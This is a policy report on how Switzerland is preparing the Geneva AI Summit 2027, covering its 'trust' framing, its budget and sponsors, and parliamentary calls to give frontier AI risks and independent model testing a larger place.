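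Rösti expanded on the theme at a business forum in Bern in September. He said that innovation was mainly the responsibility of Swiss companies and researchers. The summit's most important aim, he said, was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He made the state responsible for trust, saying it would contribute to international cooperation on regulatory questions that no country can answer alone.

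This is a more commercial version of the theme than the one the government published in August, which did not rank the two priorities. The 2025 drafts suggest that investment was part of the plan from the start. Officials wrote that Paris had focused on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as an innovative technology centre. They wanted the Geneva summit to be a similar "national catalyst" that would encourage Swiss companies, especially small ones, to use AI.

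Rösti's division of labour could also affect safety. In Seoul, the companies that build frontier models accepted specific duties, at least on paper. If companies come to Geneva to represent innovation while governments look after trust, organisers may find it harder to ask those companies whether they kept their promises. But Rösti was speaking to a Swiss business audience, and the final programme may divide the roles differently.

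### "Trust" compared with "safety"

"Safety" describes what an AI system does, such as whether it helps someone build a weapon or acts outside human control. "Trust" describes how people feel about the system, which may not match how safe it is. Patients may trust a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and distrust a diagnostic tool that works well. The Swiss government uses "trustworthy", which is closer in meaning to "safe" because a system is only trustworthy if it deserves people's trust.

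"Trustworthy" covers more than safety in the narrow sense of Britain's agenda. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, an event listing that appears to repeat the organisers' description, says that responsible AI needs transparency and broad accessibility. In 2025, UVEK and EDA said that AI can harm human rights, for example through discriminatory results, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. They also worried about unequal access to computing power. Britain had left most of these problems to other forums in 2023.

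The August announcements from the Federal Council and BAKOM omit the risks that Britain chose. Neither mentions frontier AI, misuse or loss of control, and each uses the word "safe" once, to describe how people should *use* AI. That is a limited way to think about the most capable models, because developers make some of the most important decisions before anyone uses them, including how to train a model, which tests to run and whether to release it.

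The French wording may be a little broader. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the second priority as reliable and responsible *development* and use, but omits the word "safe". This may only be the journalists' paraphrase. Under "trustworthy", governments could discuss frontier risks in Geneva, or avoid them by talking about transparency and data protection.

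France had already placed safety under a track called "Trust in AI". Switzerland has made trust more prominent, as half of the summit's theme, but that does not guarantee more time for safety. The working groups will probably matter more than the theme. Officials planned about five to prepare declarations or agreements before the summit, but their budget and brochure left the topics open.

The organisers consulted outsiders earlier than the French did. By December 2025 they had received more than 80 suggestions for topics from federal offices and other interested groups. The ICT4Peace foundation, which works on technology and security, and the GenAI Zürich conference held an invitation-only round table on 1 April 2026 and collected written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The two groups sent the results to the government months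 before it announced the theme. It is unclear how much difference these contributions made.

Organisations can also register their own events for the official "Road to Geneva" programme. One was C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a November conference near Lausanne on how countries can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. The organisers said US export controls on frontier models had made the problem urgent. Sovereignty was also one of Macron's main subjects in Paris, and it fits under both "innovation" and "trust".

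### Who is organising it

Rösti's department leads the preparations with the foreign affairs department, the department for economic affairs, education and research, and other federal offices. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate in August. She was director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025.

Gianotti has overall responsibility for coordination. The Swiss government wants her to help shape the summit's focus, persuade important people to take part and suggest initiatives. Her job resembles Anne Bouverot's in Paris, but Bouverot came with a fairly complete set of policies. Gianotti's reputation comes from running a large scientific institution that many countries pay for and use. That experience could help if governments want to build something together, such as a shared testing centre, although the Swiss government has not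 announced such a plan.

In 2025 officials recommended inviting ministers rather than heads of government. They estimated that hosting leaders would add several million francs to the cost, mainly for security and protocol. They admitted that leaders attract more attention, but thought this mattered less for Switzerland than for a large country with a powerful president. The government now calls the event "high-level", which could mean either. If only ministers come, Geneva will have less political weight than Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi, though the ministers in Seoul produced a more detailed text on severe risks than the leaders did.

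### The budget and the sponsors

The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. UVEK and EDA put Britain's spending on Bletchley at around 43 million francs and France's at €13 million without security. Geneva can be cheaper because it already has conference facilities and diplomatic missions. Switzerland also plans to hold the summit alongside AI for Good, an annual event that the International Telecommunication Union runs in the city.

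A draft budget from December 2025, when officials expected a total of 5.4 million francs, gives some idea of the plans:

- 1 million for hiring Palexpo and its services
- 600,000 for security, including cybersecurity
- 575,000 for communication and branding
- 375,000 for catering for about 2,200 people
- 85,000 for the meetings of the working groups.

The last figure looks small next to the branding because it covers only the cost of meetings. It excludes the salaries of the civil servants and outside participants who do most of the work.

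By then cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups had promised 2.5 million francs, nearly half of the draft budget. Officials offered four levels of sponsorship. A "Gold" partner, paying at least 250,000 francs, would receive a seat on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the main summit and two places at a dinner for senior executives. The cheapest level, at 5,000 francs, included one admission, although officials stressed that entry was by invitation and nobody could simply buy a ticket.

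In August the Federal Council announced that sponsors' contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The rule covers only sponsors' influence and does not limit how far Switzerland may promote its own industry as host. Among earlier hosts, Sunak courted investors mostly outside the Bletchley meeting, Macron did so from the main stage in Paris, and India added a vast trade exhibition.

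The rule is sensible but does not cover everything a sponsor might want. A company on a panel cannot change the agenda, but it can put its case to ministers at an event that a small campaign group may struggle to get into. Many civil society organisations complained about this kind of access in Paris. The government announced the rule after it had designed the sponsorship packages, and may have changed them since. It could settle the matter by publishing the list of sponsors, what each one paid and how the government chose the speakers.

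### Demands for a stronger agenda

Swiss politicians began to press for more attention to risk in the autumn of 2026. Members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Days later, Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that 30 members from the two chambers had formed a group on AI ahead of the summit and a consultation on Swiss AI rules.

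They were partly reacting to Rösti. In July he had called for international regulation of AI, but wanted it to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). That same week he said that AI governance must put people at the centre, and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Wide participation is compatible with few rules, but someone worried about extreme risks would probably want more than that.

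The most ambitious proposal was a motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues. It called on the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding treaty to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The government opposed the motion in November but partly shared its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can adopt a motion that the government opposes, so the government's opposition did not necessarily end the proposal.

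Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, made the fullest public case for a different agenda in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026). He argued that the summit must produce more than a group photograph. He asked for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy and major banks, and for standards and the capacity to test models independently. He wrote that manufacturers largely check their own models, a complaint Sunak had also made before Bletchley.

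Andrey pointed to a Swiss precedent for each task. The national test institute for cybersecurity could become an independent testing body for AI, much as the Spiez Laboratory is for chemical and biological hazards. Geneva could be where countries negotiate rules for the greatest AI risks, as Basel is for banking. He also imagined a decentralised "CERN for AI", to which Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model Apertus and its supercomputer Alps.

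Basel is the most useful comparison for a summit. The banking standards that central banks and supervisors negotiate there are not a treaty, and each country puts them into its own law. A similar arrangement for AI would be firmer than the voluntary commitments from Seoul and might be easier for the Swiss government to accept than de Ventura's proposal. The testing body would face a more basic problem, because it could examine an unreleased model only if the developer gave it access. Several companies were slow to give Britain's institute that access after Bletchley.

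Andrey also wanted to change the theme to "Innovation through Trust". He thought "bridging" suggested that trust and innovation were opposites, when people will use AI in hospitals, power grids and public offices only if they can trust it. In his view, trust depends on independent measurement. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* starts instead from shaken public confidence, which it attributes to "alarmist narratives" as well as fears about jobs, disinformation and monopolies. It presents Geneva as a chance to move the discussion beyond "doom or blind acceleration". Both approaches call for more openness, but a summit aimed mainly at reassuring the public might treat talk of extreme risk as part of the problem.

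The government has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Andrey reports that it hesitated at first but now supports a motion for greater ambition and matching funding, which he submitted with members of every parliamentary group. He also thinks officials have begun to speak more ambitiously about the summit. The government's support for the motion is only a promise to try, and we cannot infer from it which risks governments will discuss in June.

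Stricter oversight has some support abroad too. In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government called for tougher international supervision of especially capable AI systems, according to Reich (2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*). The Geneva summit is an obvious place to pursue the idea, although they were not writing about it.

These politicians want a different agenda, and Andrey wants a different theme, but none of their proposals requires putting "safety" back into the name. Andrey based his argument on how quickly AI systems are becoming more powerful, rather than on any particular accident.

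### The United Arab Emirates in 2028

The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit after Geneva, according to Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president. Digital Watch reports that he said so in New Delhi on the day he announced Geneva as the 2027 host, and that he looked forward to working with the Emirates. He did not give a name, theme or city for the Emirati summit.

The early announcement lets the Swiss plan with their successor, as Velasco and colleagues had recommended in their "troika" proposal. It is also a little awkward for them, because a few months earlier officials in Bern had listed the Gulf states among the competitors trying to draw digital diplomacy away from Geneva.
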